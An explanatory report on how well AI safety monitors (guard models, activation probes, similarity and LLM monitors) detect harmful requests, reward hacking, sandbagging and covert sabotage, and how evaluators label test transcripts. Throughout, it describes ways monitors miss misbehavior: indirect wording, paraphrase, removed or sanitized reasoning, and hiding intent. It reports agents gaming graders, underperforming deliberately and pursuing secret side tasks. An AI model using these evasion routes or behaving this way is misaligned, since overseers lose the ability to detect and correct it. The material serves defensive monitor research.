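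Karne tested four guard models, two activation probes and a similarity monitor called Latent Guard. Latent Guard computes one average of a language model's internal vectors over 100 harmful prompts and another over 100 harmless ones. A new prompt's score is its cosine similarity to the harmful average minus its similarity to the harmless average. Karne set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from real chatbot conversations.

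Karne also sent every version eight times to Gemma-4-31B-IT, the model the monitors were meant to protect, and counted a request as answered if at least one reply gave the harmful help. Gemma answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones.

| Monitor | Indirect requests flagged | Direct requests flagged | Blunt requests flagged | Recall on refused indirect requests | Recall on answered indirect requests |
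|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 43% | 79% | 94% | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 45% | 94% | 99% | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 44% | 72% | 87% | 66% | 24% |

Every monitor flagged more requests as the wording became blunter. Length can't explain this, because the median fell from 46 tokens in the indirect versions to 20 in the direct ones, then rose to 32 in the blunt ones.

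Every monitor also caught a smaller share of the requests Gemma answered than of those it refused. Karne argues that only misses on answered requests matter, since a refused request produces no harmful reply. That is mostly right for a filter, but a flag on a refused request can still alert the developer to a user looking for ways to cause harm.

The answered and refused groups contain different requests, so the gap might arise because Gemma answers the milder ones. To check this, Karne split the requests into eight categories of harm, and the gap remained in each category when the four guard models were pooled. Comparing versions of the same request avoids the problem. Gemma refused the blunt version of 344 requests but answered a softer version. The best monitor missed 153 of these (44%) and the worst missed 321 (93%). Two automated graders compared Gemma's replies with the original requests,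 and for 297 of the 344, both found at least one harmful reply.

AUROC barely reflected the problem, since it was at least 0.85 in 19 of the 21 combinations of monitor and level. But to be flagged at this threshold, a request has to score higher than 99% of the harmless prompts. If harmless scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the threshold would be 0.99, and harmful requests that all scored 0.95 would give an AUROC of 0.95 and a recall of zero.

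A monitor meant to detect requests whose answers would be harmful should not give an indirect request a lower score, because the checks required that an answer to one version would also satisfy the others. A lower score can be reasonable if the monitor is meant to estimate the user's malice, since an indirect request gives less evidence of what the user wants.

Karne also changed Qwen3Guard's internal vectors while leaving the text alone. Adding the average difference between indirect and blunt versions raised the flag rate on answered indirect requests from 26% to 100%. The rate still reached 96% when Karne computed that difference from harmless requests only, so bluntness alone seems able to trigger a flag. A random change of the same size left the rate at 26%. Karne tried this on only one guard model.

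Using two monitors together helped little. When a request was flagged if either monitor flagged it, no pair beat the best single monitor at the same 1% false-positive rate.

### Typos and paraphrases

It is harder to argue that typos changed a request than that a rewrite did. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained an activation probe to detect malicious prompts, then added an average of 3.3 small typos per prompt, mostly near the end. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, while AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993.

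The probe used the model's internal vector at the last token of the user's message. A typo changes the vectors most at the typo itself, and the effect falls below 15% of its initial size within about ten tokens. David and colleagues therefore added a short fixed text after each message and applied the probe to a vector from that text, which cut the loss of recall from 12 points to 0.6. Training the probe on prompts with typos left a loss of 3.7 points. Probes that combined the vectors from all tokens were also protected against typos near the end of the message, but not against typos in every second word, where two of them lost about 3.8 points and another lost 16.8.

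Guard models have similar trouble with paraphrases. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested six of them on replies and paraphrases of those replies. One guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave another refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", only 0.41. Of the replies that a guard confidently rated unsafe, 36% to 75% had at least one paraphrase that reversed the verdict, compared with less than 1% of those confidently rated safe. The high percentages are probably based on few replies, since several are round numbers such as 50% and 75%. Also, the same small language model both wrote the paraphrases and checked their meaning.

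Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give all paraphrases of a reply the same score. Using the average score as the target made verdicts stable, apparently by pushing all scores toward "safe", but accuracy on a separate benchmark fell. A target close to the main group of scores, leaning slightly toward "unsafe", worked better. It cut reversals by 45% to 81% with no noticeable loss of accuracy for any of the six models.

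*Style Over Substance* (2026) found that adding one sentence, without changing the content, reversed 8% to 20% of the verdicts of some safety judges. One guard model in commercial use was unaffected and another reversed 12% of its verdicts, so sensitivity to style is not inevitable. The paper recommends publishing every safety score with a measure of how much it changes when the text is restyled. This takes little effort for a monitor too.

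### Removing an agent's reasoning

An evaluator can keep an agent's actions fixed and remove the text in which the agent explains them. The most detailed experiment of this kind concerns reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the intended task. For example, an agent may write a program that passes every test but contains none of the required logic.

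Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, collected 3,632 transcripts of reward hacking by three leading models of early 2026, and 2,352 transcripts of legitimate solutions. They obtained the hacks by adding an instruction to look for ways past the tests. They also released two altered copies of each hacking transcript. In one, a language model reworded the agent's messages to remove explicit mentions of hacking. In the other, they deleted those messages and kept only the commands and their results.

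Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, used the reworded copies to train a small encoder that turns a whole transcript into 128 numbers. Every transcript $i$ has a label $R_i$ of three bits: whether the agent received the reward, whether it hacked, and whether someone had told it to hack. Training moves the embeddings so that the distance between two of them approaches

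$$d_{ij}=\tfrac{2}{3}\,\|R_i-R_j\|_1$$

where $\|R_i-R_j\|_1$ is the number of bits that differ. A successful hack has the label (1, 1, 1) and an ordinary solution (1, 0, 0). They differ in two bits, so their target distance is 4/3. An agent that was told to hack but solved the task honestly has the label (1, 0, 1) and a target distance of 2/3 from both. The final monitor is a logistic regression on the 128 numbers.

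Belenky and colleagues tested it on 690 transcripts from tasks that the encoder had not met in training.

| Transcripts used to train the encoder | Transcripts in the test | AUROC | Recall at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | With reasoning | 0.947 | 83% |
| With reasoning | Reasoning removed | 0.62 | 9% |
| Reasoning removed | Reasoning removed | 0.76 | 23% |

When the transcripts included reasoning, the encoder had about the same AUROC as GPT-5.4 used as an LLM judge, at a ten-thousandth of the cost by a rough estimate. It caught fewer than one in ten hacks when the transcripts had no reasoning.

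Taken alone, the second row understates how much the actions reveal, because the encoder had never been trained on transcripts without reasoning. Retraining removes that handicap, and the third row shows that commands and their results contain some evidence of hacking, though this encoder could not use much of it. The hacks it caught often included commands that search for or open the files used to check the work, while those it missed consisted mostly of ordinary commands for listing, reading and searching files, which looked like legitimate work.

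A stronger monitor may be better at detecting hacks from the actions alone. When Bercovich and colleagues removed the reasoning, GPT-5.4's AUROC fell only from 0.97 to 0.92, although its recall at 5% false positives fell from 82% to 44%. However, GPT-5.4's average score for legitimate transcripts was exactly the same with and without reasoning, so the team apparently removed the reasoning only from the hacks. This weakens the comparison, because the hacks then lacked explanations while the legitimate transcripts still included theirs.

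### Label leakage

Transcripts can also contain the label, or something close to it. The original hack transcripts still included the instruction to hack in the agent's first message. Belenky and colleagues found that a bag-of-words classifier, which counts words and ignores their order, reached an AUROC of about 0.97 on these transcripts using only the first two actions. This score was higher than their encoder's best result and required no evidence that the agent had gone on to hack anything, so they excluded the transcripts.

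The reworded copies also leaked, because some agents still described themselves as part of an authorized security test. A language model found such remarks in 1,246 of the 3,632 hacks but in only 2 of 2,378 transcripts in which agents received the instruction and did not hack. Belenky and colleagues dropped all the hacks with such remarks.

A language model had reworded the messages in the hacks but not those in the legitimate transcripts, and this remaining difference could matter a good deal. The encoder could partly be detecting the rewriter's style, which would also disappear when the reasoning is removed. Rewording the legitimate transcripts the same way would settle this.

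The results make it unlikely that the encoder detects only the instruction to hack. Its AUROC was 0.965 for distinguishing hacking transcripts from legitimate transcripts by agents that never received the instruction. The AUROC was 0.947 against all legitimate transcripts, including 248 from agents that received the instruction and did not hack. Because AUROC is an average over the legitimate transcripts, it must have been about 0.93 for those 248.

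The task can also help predict a transcript's label if agents hack some tasks more often than others. Belenky and colleagues checked this for the encoder trained without reasoning by comparing hacks only with legitimate attempts at the same task. Both have the same task description, so it can't help separate them. The within-task AUROC was 0.72, the same as for all tasks together in that analysis (the main result for this encoder was 0.76). So the encoder was using differences in what agents did. The check did not cover the encoder trained with reasoning, which is the one a developer would want to use.

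A word-count classifier is also the simplest way to look for leaks that nobody anticipated. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes a fair comparison, in which the classifier gets counts of words, word pairs and short strings of letters, and uses the same labels, training and test split, and threshold-setting procedure as the monitor. If the classifier does as well as the monitor, the monitor's accuracy is no evidence that the monitor detects more than wording.

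Leakage can hide an effect as well as exaggerate one. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) tested whether a probe meant to detect that a prompt is a test merely detects the format of test questions. Some of the rewritten prompts accidentally included answers. Once the researchers removed those, the probe became more likely to classify the rewrites as tests, so the leak had hidden the influence of format.

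### Whether a monitor should rely on reasoning text

Belenky and colleagues defend their encoder's dependence on reasoning by pointing out that a deployed monitor normally receives that text. A more basic defense is that some definitions of unsafe behavior include intent. An agent may run the same command whether it prints a password by mistake or to leak it, and the reasoning may be the only visible evidence of intent. Final answers are a poor substitute because they often omit what the reasoning reveals. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), models often acknowledged in their reasoning that a misleading hint had influenced them, but in 55.4% of those cases they did not mention it in the answer.

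Reward hacking is harder to defend in this way. A program that passes the tests without doing the work is a hack whatever the agent wrote about it, so a monitor should be able to detect it from the program and the tests. Some unsafe behavior is easy to detect from actions. When Hollinsworth and colleagues gave agents secret side tasks, the best text monitor without access to reasoning reached an AUROC of 0.977, and a probe on the agent's internal vectors reached 0.987.

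The reasoning in these datasets may also be unusually revealing. Every hack in *Terminal Wrench* followed an instruction to hack. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Stickland (2026) tested the effect of such instructions by adding an irrelevant detail to a task, such as a remark about an airline's treatment of its workers. The user either mentioned the detail casually or told the model to act on it and conceal having done so. When the detail changed the model's behavior, a monitor given the reasoning and the detail to look for detected the influence in 60% to 94% of the cases with an instruction. With a casual mention, detection was 41 to 46 percentage points lower in two of the four types of task, 11 points lower in a third and about the same in the fourth.

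Developers can unintentionally make it harder to detect what influences a model's choices. In one type of task, Duzan and Stickland added a system prompt that a developer might use to keep a model focused on practical factors. Detection of the casual details fell from 16% to 5%, but the details still influenced the model's choices. They also cite earlier work in which training a model against a monitor of its reasoning taught the model to hide its intentions.

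Sometimes even the whole transcript is not enough to identify unsafe behavior. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a language model the task, the transcript and the outcome for 40 agent runs and asked which were reward hacks. The model was right 36% of the time, missing 65% of the hacks and flagging 62.5% of the legitimate runs. This is worse than guessing, which suggests that these cases were unusually deceptive, so the figure is not a general error rate. Determining the correct labels required evidence from outside the transcript, such as the grader's code and a record of what had affected the reward. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) builds such evidence into the task by placing the solution and the tests in a monitored folder.

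On balance, it is legitimate for a monitor to use reasoning text, but the results apply only where the agent writes down its reasoning, the developer keeps it, and no one has trained the agent to make that reasoning look harmless. A developer can test how much the results depend on these conditions by scoring the same transcripts with the reasoning intact, neutrally reworded, and removed. When Belenky and colleagues neutrally reworded the reasoning in 30 hacks their monitor had caught, the monitor still caught 23.

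### Training on matched wordings

Karne also tested whether training could make a guard model less sensitive to wording. He fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the harmful requests and tested it on the other 197. Gemma had answered the indirect versions of 105 of those 197. After each round of training, he reset the threshold to give a false-positive rate of 1%. The last column shows average recall on 24 other sets of harmful prompts.

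| Training data | Recall on answered indirect requests | Indirect harmless requests flagged | Recall on other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in original wording, ordinary harmless prompts | 42% | 0.2% | 46% |
| Harmful requests at three levels, ordinary harmless prompts | 98% | 16.1% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests at three levels | 89% | 1.1% | 55% |
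| The same, plus hard negatives | 91% | 2.1% | 44% |
| Original wording, plus hard negatives | 4% | 0.0% | 33% |

Training on all three versions of the harmful requests raised recall to 98%, but the guard also began to flag harmless requests that were worded indirectly. Every indirectly worded request in its training data had been labeled "unsafe". Karne corrected this by rewriting harmless requests at the same three levels. Recall then fell to 89%, but the guard flagged few indirect harmless requests.

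Hard negatives are safe prompts that closely resemble harmful ones, and they are meant to reduce false alarms. Karne took 1,350 of them from OR-Bench, a collection of safe prompts that models tend to refuse. Adding them to the balanced version erased its entire gain on other benchmarks. With the same addition, the version trained on original wording caught only 4% of the answered indirect requests. Many OR-Bench prompts approach a sensitive subject indirectly and are labeled safe, so the guard apparently learned to treat indirect requests on such subjects as safe.

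According to the theory of labeled data, labels help only if the unwanted feature varies separately from them, so every style of wording has to appear in both safe and unsafe examples. The balanced version did not meet this condition for alarming words, and its false-positive rate on XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous, rose from 0.4% to 9.4%. Adding harmless requests with such words at all three levels, along with a penalty for changing scores on harmless text, lowered the rate to 4.8%.

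The 89% probably overstates the guard's performance somewhat, because the same language model wrote the indirect versions for training and testing, and the guard may have learned some patterns in that model's writing. The rise from 44% to 55% on prompts from other sources is better evidence of what a developer could expect.

### Embeddings trained on shared intent

A similarity monitor's score depends on which texts its encoder places close together, and training can change that too. Liao, Wang and colleagues (*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, 2026) studied users who spread questions serving one aim across separate conversations. In their harmless example, someone building a robot asks about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. General-purpose embeddings place such questions far apart because their subjects differ. Liao and colleagues fine-tuned MiniLM, an encoder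 with 22 million parameters, to place questions close together if they share an aim and far apart if they don't.

They then used each question to search for the others with the same aim. The fine-tuned encoder found 76.6% of them in its first ten results, compared with 69.1% for the original MiniLM and 71.9% for the best of three general-purpose encoders with about 600 million parameters. After a language model paraphrased the questions, the figures fell to 64.9%, 53.0% and 58.8%, respectively. Training on the right kind of pair helped more than using an encoder over 25 times larger, although paraphrasing lowered the fine-tuned encoder's result by about 12 percentage points.

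Questions on the same topic but with a different aim remained the main difficulty. In a collection with 50,000 real chatbot queries, the fine-tuned encoder's top result had the right aim 95.7% of the time. Liao and colleagues then added, for every question, five others that were similar in meaning but had a different aim. The fine-tuned encoder's score fell to 77.2%, compared with 73.0% for the best general-purpose encoder. In the hardest version of the test, the five encoders found a correct match for 51% to 62% of the questions with a harmful aim and 88% to 96% of the harmless ones.

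Liao and colleagues tested short questions, not agent transcripts. To train an encoder to detect credential misuse in the same way, a developer would need examples of misuse in different settings, along with contrasting examples of authorized token use in those same settings. Without the authorized examples, the encoder could learn to group transcripts by whether they mention tokens.

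## Comparisons with labeled transcripts

Training or testing a monitor requires transcripts labeled as misuse or authorized use. The most common evidence for a monitor is its agreement with these labels. An evaluator collects transcripts, labels each one, and reports the monitor's recall and false-positive rate against the labels. Errors in the labels distort both figures. Random errors make a good monitor look worse than it is. If the monitor's errors match those in the labels, it looks better than it is, and the evaluator can't detect the problem from these figures.

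### How to label transcripts

Labeling starts from a written definition, such as the definition of credential misuse and its exclusions. Dubois and colleagues recommend keeping everything that determines a label in one document, the rubric, with examples that fit each category and examples that don't. For credential misuse, these could include the borderline cases that helped refine the definition, such as the agent that takes a token from a log file. Later decisions about what counts also belong in the rubric. If the evaluator writes them only into an LLM judge's prompt, the judge and the human coders will apply different definitions.

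Next, the evaluator chooses transcripts. A random sample would contain few unsafe ones, so Dubois and colleagues suggest sampling from every category and from scores near the threshold. The sample must include transcripts the monitor did not flag, because reviewing only flagged ones reveals false alarms but no misses.

At least two people label each transcript independently. One careful reader is enough for a plain fact, such as whether a command ran, but not for a judgment, such as whether a request implied permission. The labelers should not know the monitor's scores or what result the evaluator hopes for, and should receive the transcripts in random order.

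The evaluator then measures how well the coders agree. In this invented example, two coders have labeled 200 transcripts.

| Invented data | Coder B: unsafe | Coder B: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: unsafe | 10 | 10 |
| Coder A: safe | 10 | 170 |

They agree on 180 of 200 transcripts, or 90%. But most transcripts are safe, so two people who labeled at random would also agree often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

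$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Each coder called 10% of the transcripts unsafe. If they had labeled transcripts at random at those rates, both would have called 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of transcripts unsafe and 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% safe, so $p_e$ is 0.82. Kappa is therefore 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The low value is appropriate because the coders agreed on only 10 of the 30 transcripts that at least one of them called unsafe.

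Krippendorff's alpha uses disagreement instead:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected from pooling all the labels and reassigning them at random. In the example, alpha is 0.45. Alpha also works with more than two coders, missing labels and graded scales. By a common convention, alpha should be at least 0.80, or at least 0.67 for tentative conclusions.

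Both statistics depend on the mix of transcripts. If each coder had called half of the 200 transcripts unsafe and still disagreed on 20, kappa would be 0.80. Evaluators should therefore publish the table of counts as well. They should also correct for chance when they compare an LLM judge with reference labels. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that raw agreement exceeded chance-corrected agreement by 33 to 41 percentage points for all 21 judges it tested.

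The coders then discuss their disagreements. Some are slips, which they can correct. Others come from a gap in the definition, and the evaluator must amend the rubric and have the coders relabel every transcript the change affects. A majority vote is faster but does not distinguish slips from gaps. Discarding disputed transcripts leaves only the clear cases, which makes the test easier than the monitor's real task. It is better to keep them and report results with and without them.

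Finally, the test set must exclude any transcripts used to adjust the monitor or the rubric or to choose the threshold. The evaluator should set it aside early and keep all transcripts of the same task either in the test set or outside it, so that earlier exposure to a task can't improve the monitor's test results.

### Validation in Inspect Scout

Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that AISI built with Meridian Labs, automates the comparison with labels. According to Meridian Labs' *Validation*, the evaluator lists transcript IDs with the value the judge should return for each, such as true or false. The tool then shows the percentage of matches and marks each transcript the judge got wrong.

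That percentage has the same weakness as raw agreement between coders. If 5% of the transcripts are unsafe, a judge that always returns "false" matches on 95% of them. Also, when a judge returns several findings under one label, one finding with the expected value is enough for a match. A judge could therefore flag the wrong passage of an unsafe transcript and still be scored as correct.

Meridian Labs calls a validation set a "rough heuristic" for how changes to a prompt affect results. This caution is warranted for small sets, because recall measured on them is imprecise. If a set contains 20 unsafe transcripts and the judge catches 18, the judge's measured recall is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. Dubois and colleagues list the right sample size as an open question.

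Their own example shows how easily a test set can become a development set. They built a judge to detect refusals in security tasks, and one researcher labeled the validation transcripts. The judge chose the same label as the researcher, out of four categories, on 99.0% of 400 samples. While reviewing the results, the team noticed that some agents abandoned tasks by claiming they were unsolvable. They widened the definition of indirect refusal to include this and compared the judge with the validation set again. This is a good way to improve a definition, but the second comparison is no longer an independent test. The 99.0% also measures agreement with only one person, and another reader might have chosen different labels.

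### MALT

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, used LLM monitors to find cheating in its evaluations but had no labeled transcripts to check them against. In October 2025 it introduced MALT, a collection of 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. MALT focuses on reward hacking and on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. People reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts, of which 1,676 contain a labeled behavior and 1,014 are benign. METR presumes that the other 8,229 are benign and expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong.

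A 6% error rate in the labels is too high for measuring a good monitor. At that rate, about 494 of the 8,229 presumed-benign transcripts would be mislabeled. A monitor that caught 80% of those and flagged no truly benign transcripts would still appear to have 395 false alarms. Its apparent false-positive rate would be 4.8%, close to the limit of about 5% that METR estimated its staff could handle. METR avoided this problem by reporting results only for the reviewed transcripts.

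METR tested monitors that use prompted language models instead of embeddings. Each monitor received the transcript in pieces, with the first five messages repeated in every piece for context, and returned a score from 0 to 10. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best monitors caught 87% of reward hacks and 78% of sandbagging. But the monitors missed some obvious cases. One agent that was asked to make a program faster instead slowed the scoring script's clock by a factor of 1,000, and a monitor based on o4-mini scored the transcript 0.

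METR found reward hacks through unusual scores, automated classification and searches for words such as "cheating", "exploit" and "hack". It then checked each one by hand, so the labels are fairly trustworthy, but hacks that lack such words are probably underrepresented. That would inflate the measured recall of any monitor that responds to the same words, a particular concern for similarity monitors.

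Most of the unsafe examples are also artificial. METR obtained 1,505 of the 1,676 (90%) by instructing a model to misbehave. The model often mentioned the instruction in its reasoning, so another model edited the text, for example from "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task". The edit removes the reference to the instruction, but such a blunt statement is still easy for a monitor to catch. Natural examples are more realistic but scarce. METR has 103 of reward hacking and none of the most severe kinds of sandbagging. It concludes that strong performance on MALT is neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real risks.

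### AutoMonitor-Bench

In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) also tested prompted language models instead of embeddings. Their dataset has 1,505 pairs, each with a harmful and a benign response to the same task. These pairs would suit a test of similarity monitors, since recognizing the subject does not help to distinguish the two responses.

The source of the labels differs by category:

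- **Safety and permission violations.** For harmful questions, the labels come from an older collection in which people chose the better of two replies. A reply can be the worse of two without being unsafe, so some of the monitors' apparent errors may be errors in the labels. The coding pairs come from collections of secure and insecure programs for the same task.
- **Sycophancy and bias.** Yang and colleagues kept a case only if the model answered correctly without a misleading cue and switched to the cued wrong answer when the cue was present. This separates the cue's influence from ordinary mistakes, but the label depends on a second run that the monitor does not receive.
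- **Specification gaming.** Here a model exploits a loophole to appear successful. Yang and colleagues gave models flawed incentives or shortcuts without telling them to cheat, which is more realistic than an instruction to misbehave. Two experts had to agree that a response was gaming. This rule makes the positive labels more reliable but excludes the disputed cases, where a monitor would probably struggle most.

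Across 22 language models, those that missed less misbehavior tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). Asking monitors to quote evidence reduced misses on safety violations but sharply increased false alarms. Much of this pattern could reflect how readily each model answers "yes" rather than how well it distinguishes the two halves of a pair. The monitors gave only yes-or-no verdicts, so Yang and colleagues could not compare them at the same false-alarm rate. A few models did fairly well on both measures, so some monitors can be better than others despite the trade-off.

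Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model on 153,581 examples. It got better at detecting safety violations but missed 70% of specification gaming, up from 49% before training. Good results on one labeled behavior are therefore weak evidence that a monitor will detect unfamiliar ones.

### Probes compared with LLM monitors

The strongest recent evidence for vector-based monitors comes from Hollinsworth and colleagues, who compared activation probes with LLM monitors on their agents. Some runs included a secret side task, such as leaking passwords, while others included only an ordinary task. An LLM judge marked the first step that served the side task, and the team labeled that step and all later ones unsafe. They labeled earlier steps, and every step of the ordinary runs, safe.

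To score a step, the team appended a question such as "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?", followed by the answer "Yes" or "No". The step's score was the difference between the probe's scores for the two answers. The LLM monitors read the agent's messages, commands and results, but not its reasoning. The table shows recall at a false-positive rate of 1% in BashArena, one of the two test environments.

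| Agent | Activation probe | Claude Haiku 5.5 as monitor | Agent's own model as monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73% | 35% | 42% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 66% | 51% | No flags possible at 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 48% | 76% |

These differences are large, but AUROC barely reflects them. For Qwen3.5, the probe's AUROC was 0.980 and Haiku's was 0.976. The probes also cost far less to run. The results are good evidence that a monitor built on vectors can detect behavior and not only subject matter. The safe examples include steps that the same agents took before they began the side task, so a probe that merely recognized the side-task instruction would have raised many false alarms.

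The probes' advantage shrinks or reverses under other conditions. In the second environment, SHADE-Arena, GPT-6.1 Sol matched the best probe on Kimi K3 at a 1% false-positive rate. At 5% on Nemotron-3 Ultra, Haiku caught 89% of the unsafe steps and the best probe caught 79%. Several LLM monitors could not be set to a 1% false-positive rate because more than 1% of safe steps received the highest score, which the team also assigned when a monitor refused to judge a step. Coarse scores and provider safety filters therefore explain part of the gap. The probes were trained on 152,980 labeled examples, so the result does not carry over to a similarity monitor with ten reference texts.

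The labeling excluded some difficult cases from the test. In one SHADE-Arena scenario, Kimi K3 completed the side task in 24 of 25 runs, but the judge marked a side-task step in only 4. The team dropped every run without a marked step, including 20 successful attacks, so missing those attacks did not lower any monitor's recall.

### Behavior defined by intent

Some constructs, such as intentional misalignment, are hard to label even for careful coders. A model's reasoning text may be the only visible evidence of intent, and without it, sabotage could look identical to an error in the transcript.

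Labels are least certain for difficult transcripts, where monitors most need testing. An evaluator might create a difficult example by removing the agent's incriminating remarks until the monitor no longer flags the transcript. By then the coders may also be unable to tell whether it is unsafe, so the monitor's failure to flag it is weak evidence of a flaw.

One solution is to label something more observable. METR labels cases where an agent gives up on a task with ample resources left, such as one that stopped after using 50.2% of its tokens. METR warns that such behavior can have benign causes, so the label records only the behavior, not its cause. Hollinsworth and colleagues similarly avoid defining deception. Their training labels mark statements that contradict a fact established earlier in the transcript, and readers can check for such contradictions.

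Validating a monitor against the label "gives up early" can show only that it detects giving up early. Evidence that it detects sandbagging has to come from another source, such as a comparison of the model's performance across tasks. If the evaluator needs to keep intent in the definition, coders should have a "cannot tell" category. The share of transcripts in that category is useful because it shows how often coders could not judge intent from the transcript.

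### LLM judges as a source of labels

People can't label hundreds of thousands of steps, so evaluators increasingly use LLM judges. They usually justify these judges by their correlation with human ratings. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues object in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) that this correlation shows little if the human ratings are poor. They examined how researchers used a well-known set of human ratings of summaries. The original raters scored fluency from 1 to 5 based on whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical. Later studies gave LLM judges different definitions and scales, or no definition, and one study confused poor fluency with a speech disorder. A high correlation between these judges' scores and the human ratings would not show that the judges had applied the intended criterion.

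Chehbouni and colleagues also cite evidence that judges mix up criteria such as fluency and relevance, which is a failure of discriminant validity. The same can happen with safety. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reviews earlier research in which judges gave more weight to completeness, politeness and formatting than to whether an answer was correct or safe.

A natural reply is that evaluators can validate a judge like any other measure. The critics' later work, *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), supports this. *LLJ Cards* provides 45 questions for designing and documenting a judge, including what its criteria miss, whether the test set contains hard cases, and what harm wrong verdicts could cause. It treats correlation with a reference as only one aspect of validity.

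Hollinsworth and colleagues used Claude Haiku 5.5 as a judge to label each step without seeing the agent's reasoning or the earlier steps. When it received the identical request again, it repeated 95% to 97% of its labels. On a sample from SHADE-Arena that overrepresented difficult steps, it kept 90% of its labels when it also saw the agent's reasoning and 83% when it saw the full transcript. The labels were therefore less dependable than they had appeared when the request was repeated. Most of the changes involved steps that the judge had first called undecidable, and few were reversals between "side task" and "benign".

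A stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, then judged 40 disputed SHADE-Arena steps using the full transcript. It agreed with the original label on 9 and with the label that accounted for the reasoning on 22. These were the hardest cases, and adding the reasoning changed fewer than 3% of labels across all SHADE-Arena steps. Still, errors at that rate matter when an evaluator is measuring a false-positive rate of 1%. The experimental design limits the effect of these errors because it counts every step of an ordinary run as safe, whatever the judge's verdict.

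Two judges that share a weakness will confirm each other's mistakes, so using a second judge does not guarantee an independent check. The same problem arises when a judge and a monitor share a weakness. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) therefore measures whether judges make errors on the same cases, in addition to accuracy and agreement.

### Criterion contamination

Criterion contamination occurs when the reference label depends on the same irrelevant cues as the measure being tested. Suppose 100 of 1,000 transcripts contain credential misuse, and in 60 of those the agent writes openly about theft. Another 60 transcripts are harmless security lessons with similar language. A monitor flags all 120 transcripts with this language, and an LLM judge labels the same 120 unsafe. The monitor and the judge agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, but the monitor has caught only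 60% of the misuse, and half of its flags are wrong.

A comparison can be contaminated if a coder who knows the monitor's score defers to it, or if a keyword search supplies most of the unsafe examples. A developer may also train a classifier on one judge's labels and test it on new labels from the same judge, which shows only that the classifier imitates the judge. Xiao's proof covers the extreme case, in which even a perfect AUROC against text-based labels guarantees nothing about behavior.

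Agreement between coders doesn't rule out a shared cue, since people can also rely on the same cue. Labels from server records, task outcomes or an experimenter's instructions to the agent are a better check, and having them for a subset of transcripts is enough for a useful comparison. If a monitor's recall is 90% against a judge's labels and 60% against server records for the same transcripts, the judge and the monitor probably rely on the same cue, provided that both sets of labels cover the same kinds of misuse.

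In the sabotage tests, Claude Haiku 5.5 both labeled the steps and served as one of the competing monitors. If the same cues influenced it in both roles, that contamination should have raised its measured recall relative to the probe's. The probe still caught more unsafe steps in all three BashArena comparisons, so this form of contamination can't explain the probe's advantage.

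## False-positive clusters found in deployed monitoring

A false-positive cluster is a group of similar harmless transcripts that a monitor repeatedly flags. A deployed monitor processes kinds of harmless transcripts that were missing from the labeled test sets, and it tends to repeat its mistakes on similar texts. A single cluster can account for hundreds of false alarms, and its subject suggests what the monitor is responding to.

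### How a cluster audit works

A cluster audit needs a sample of real transcripts, the monitor's flags, and a separate opinion on each transcript. It has five steps:

1. A language model summarizes each transcript by answering a fixed question, such as "What did the user ask the assistant to do?"
2. An encoder turns each summary into an embedding.
3. An algorithm groups embeddings that lie close together. A common one, k-means, starts with a chosen number of center points and assigns each embedding to the nearest. It then moves each center to the average of its group and repeats the process until the groups stop changing.
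4. The developer computes two figures for each cluster: the share of transcripts that the monitor flagged, and the average of a concern score from people or from another model.
5. The developer reads transcripts from the clusters where the two figures diverge. Many flags with low concern suggest false alarms, and few flags with high concern suggest misses.

Embeddings group summaries largely by subject. This is a weakness in a similarity monitor, but it is useful in an audit, where the developer wants to know which subjects trigger false alarms. If the question in step 1 produces summaries that leave out who gave permission, authorized and unauthorized password changes will land in the same cluster.

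| Invented data | Transcripts | Flagged | Average concern (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan meals | 2,000 | 2 (0.1%) | 1.0 |
| Replace leaked passwords | 400 | 180 (45%) | 1.2 |
| Write phishing emails | 150 | 105 (70%) | 4.4 |
| Translate messages that ask for login codes | 120 | 6 (5%) | 3.9 |

The password cluster holds 15% of these transcripts and 61% of the flags, so one correction could remove most of the reviewers' wasted work. The translation cluster probably contains unsafe transcripts that the monitor didn't flag. Flag rates and concern scores have different scales, so a developer with thousands of clusters can rank them on each measure and start with those whose ranks differ most.

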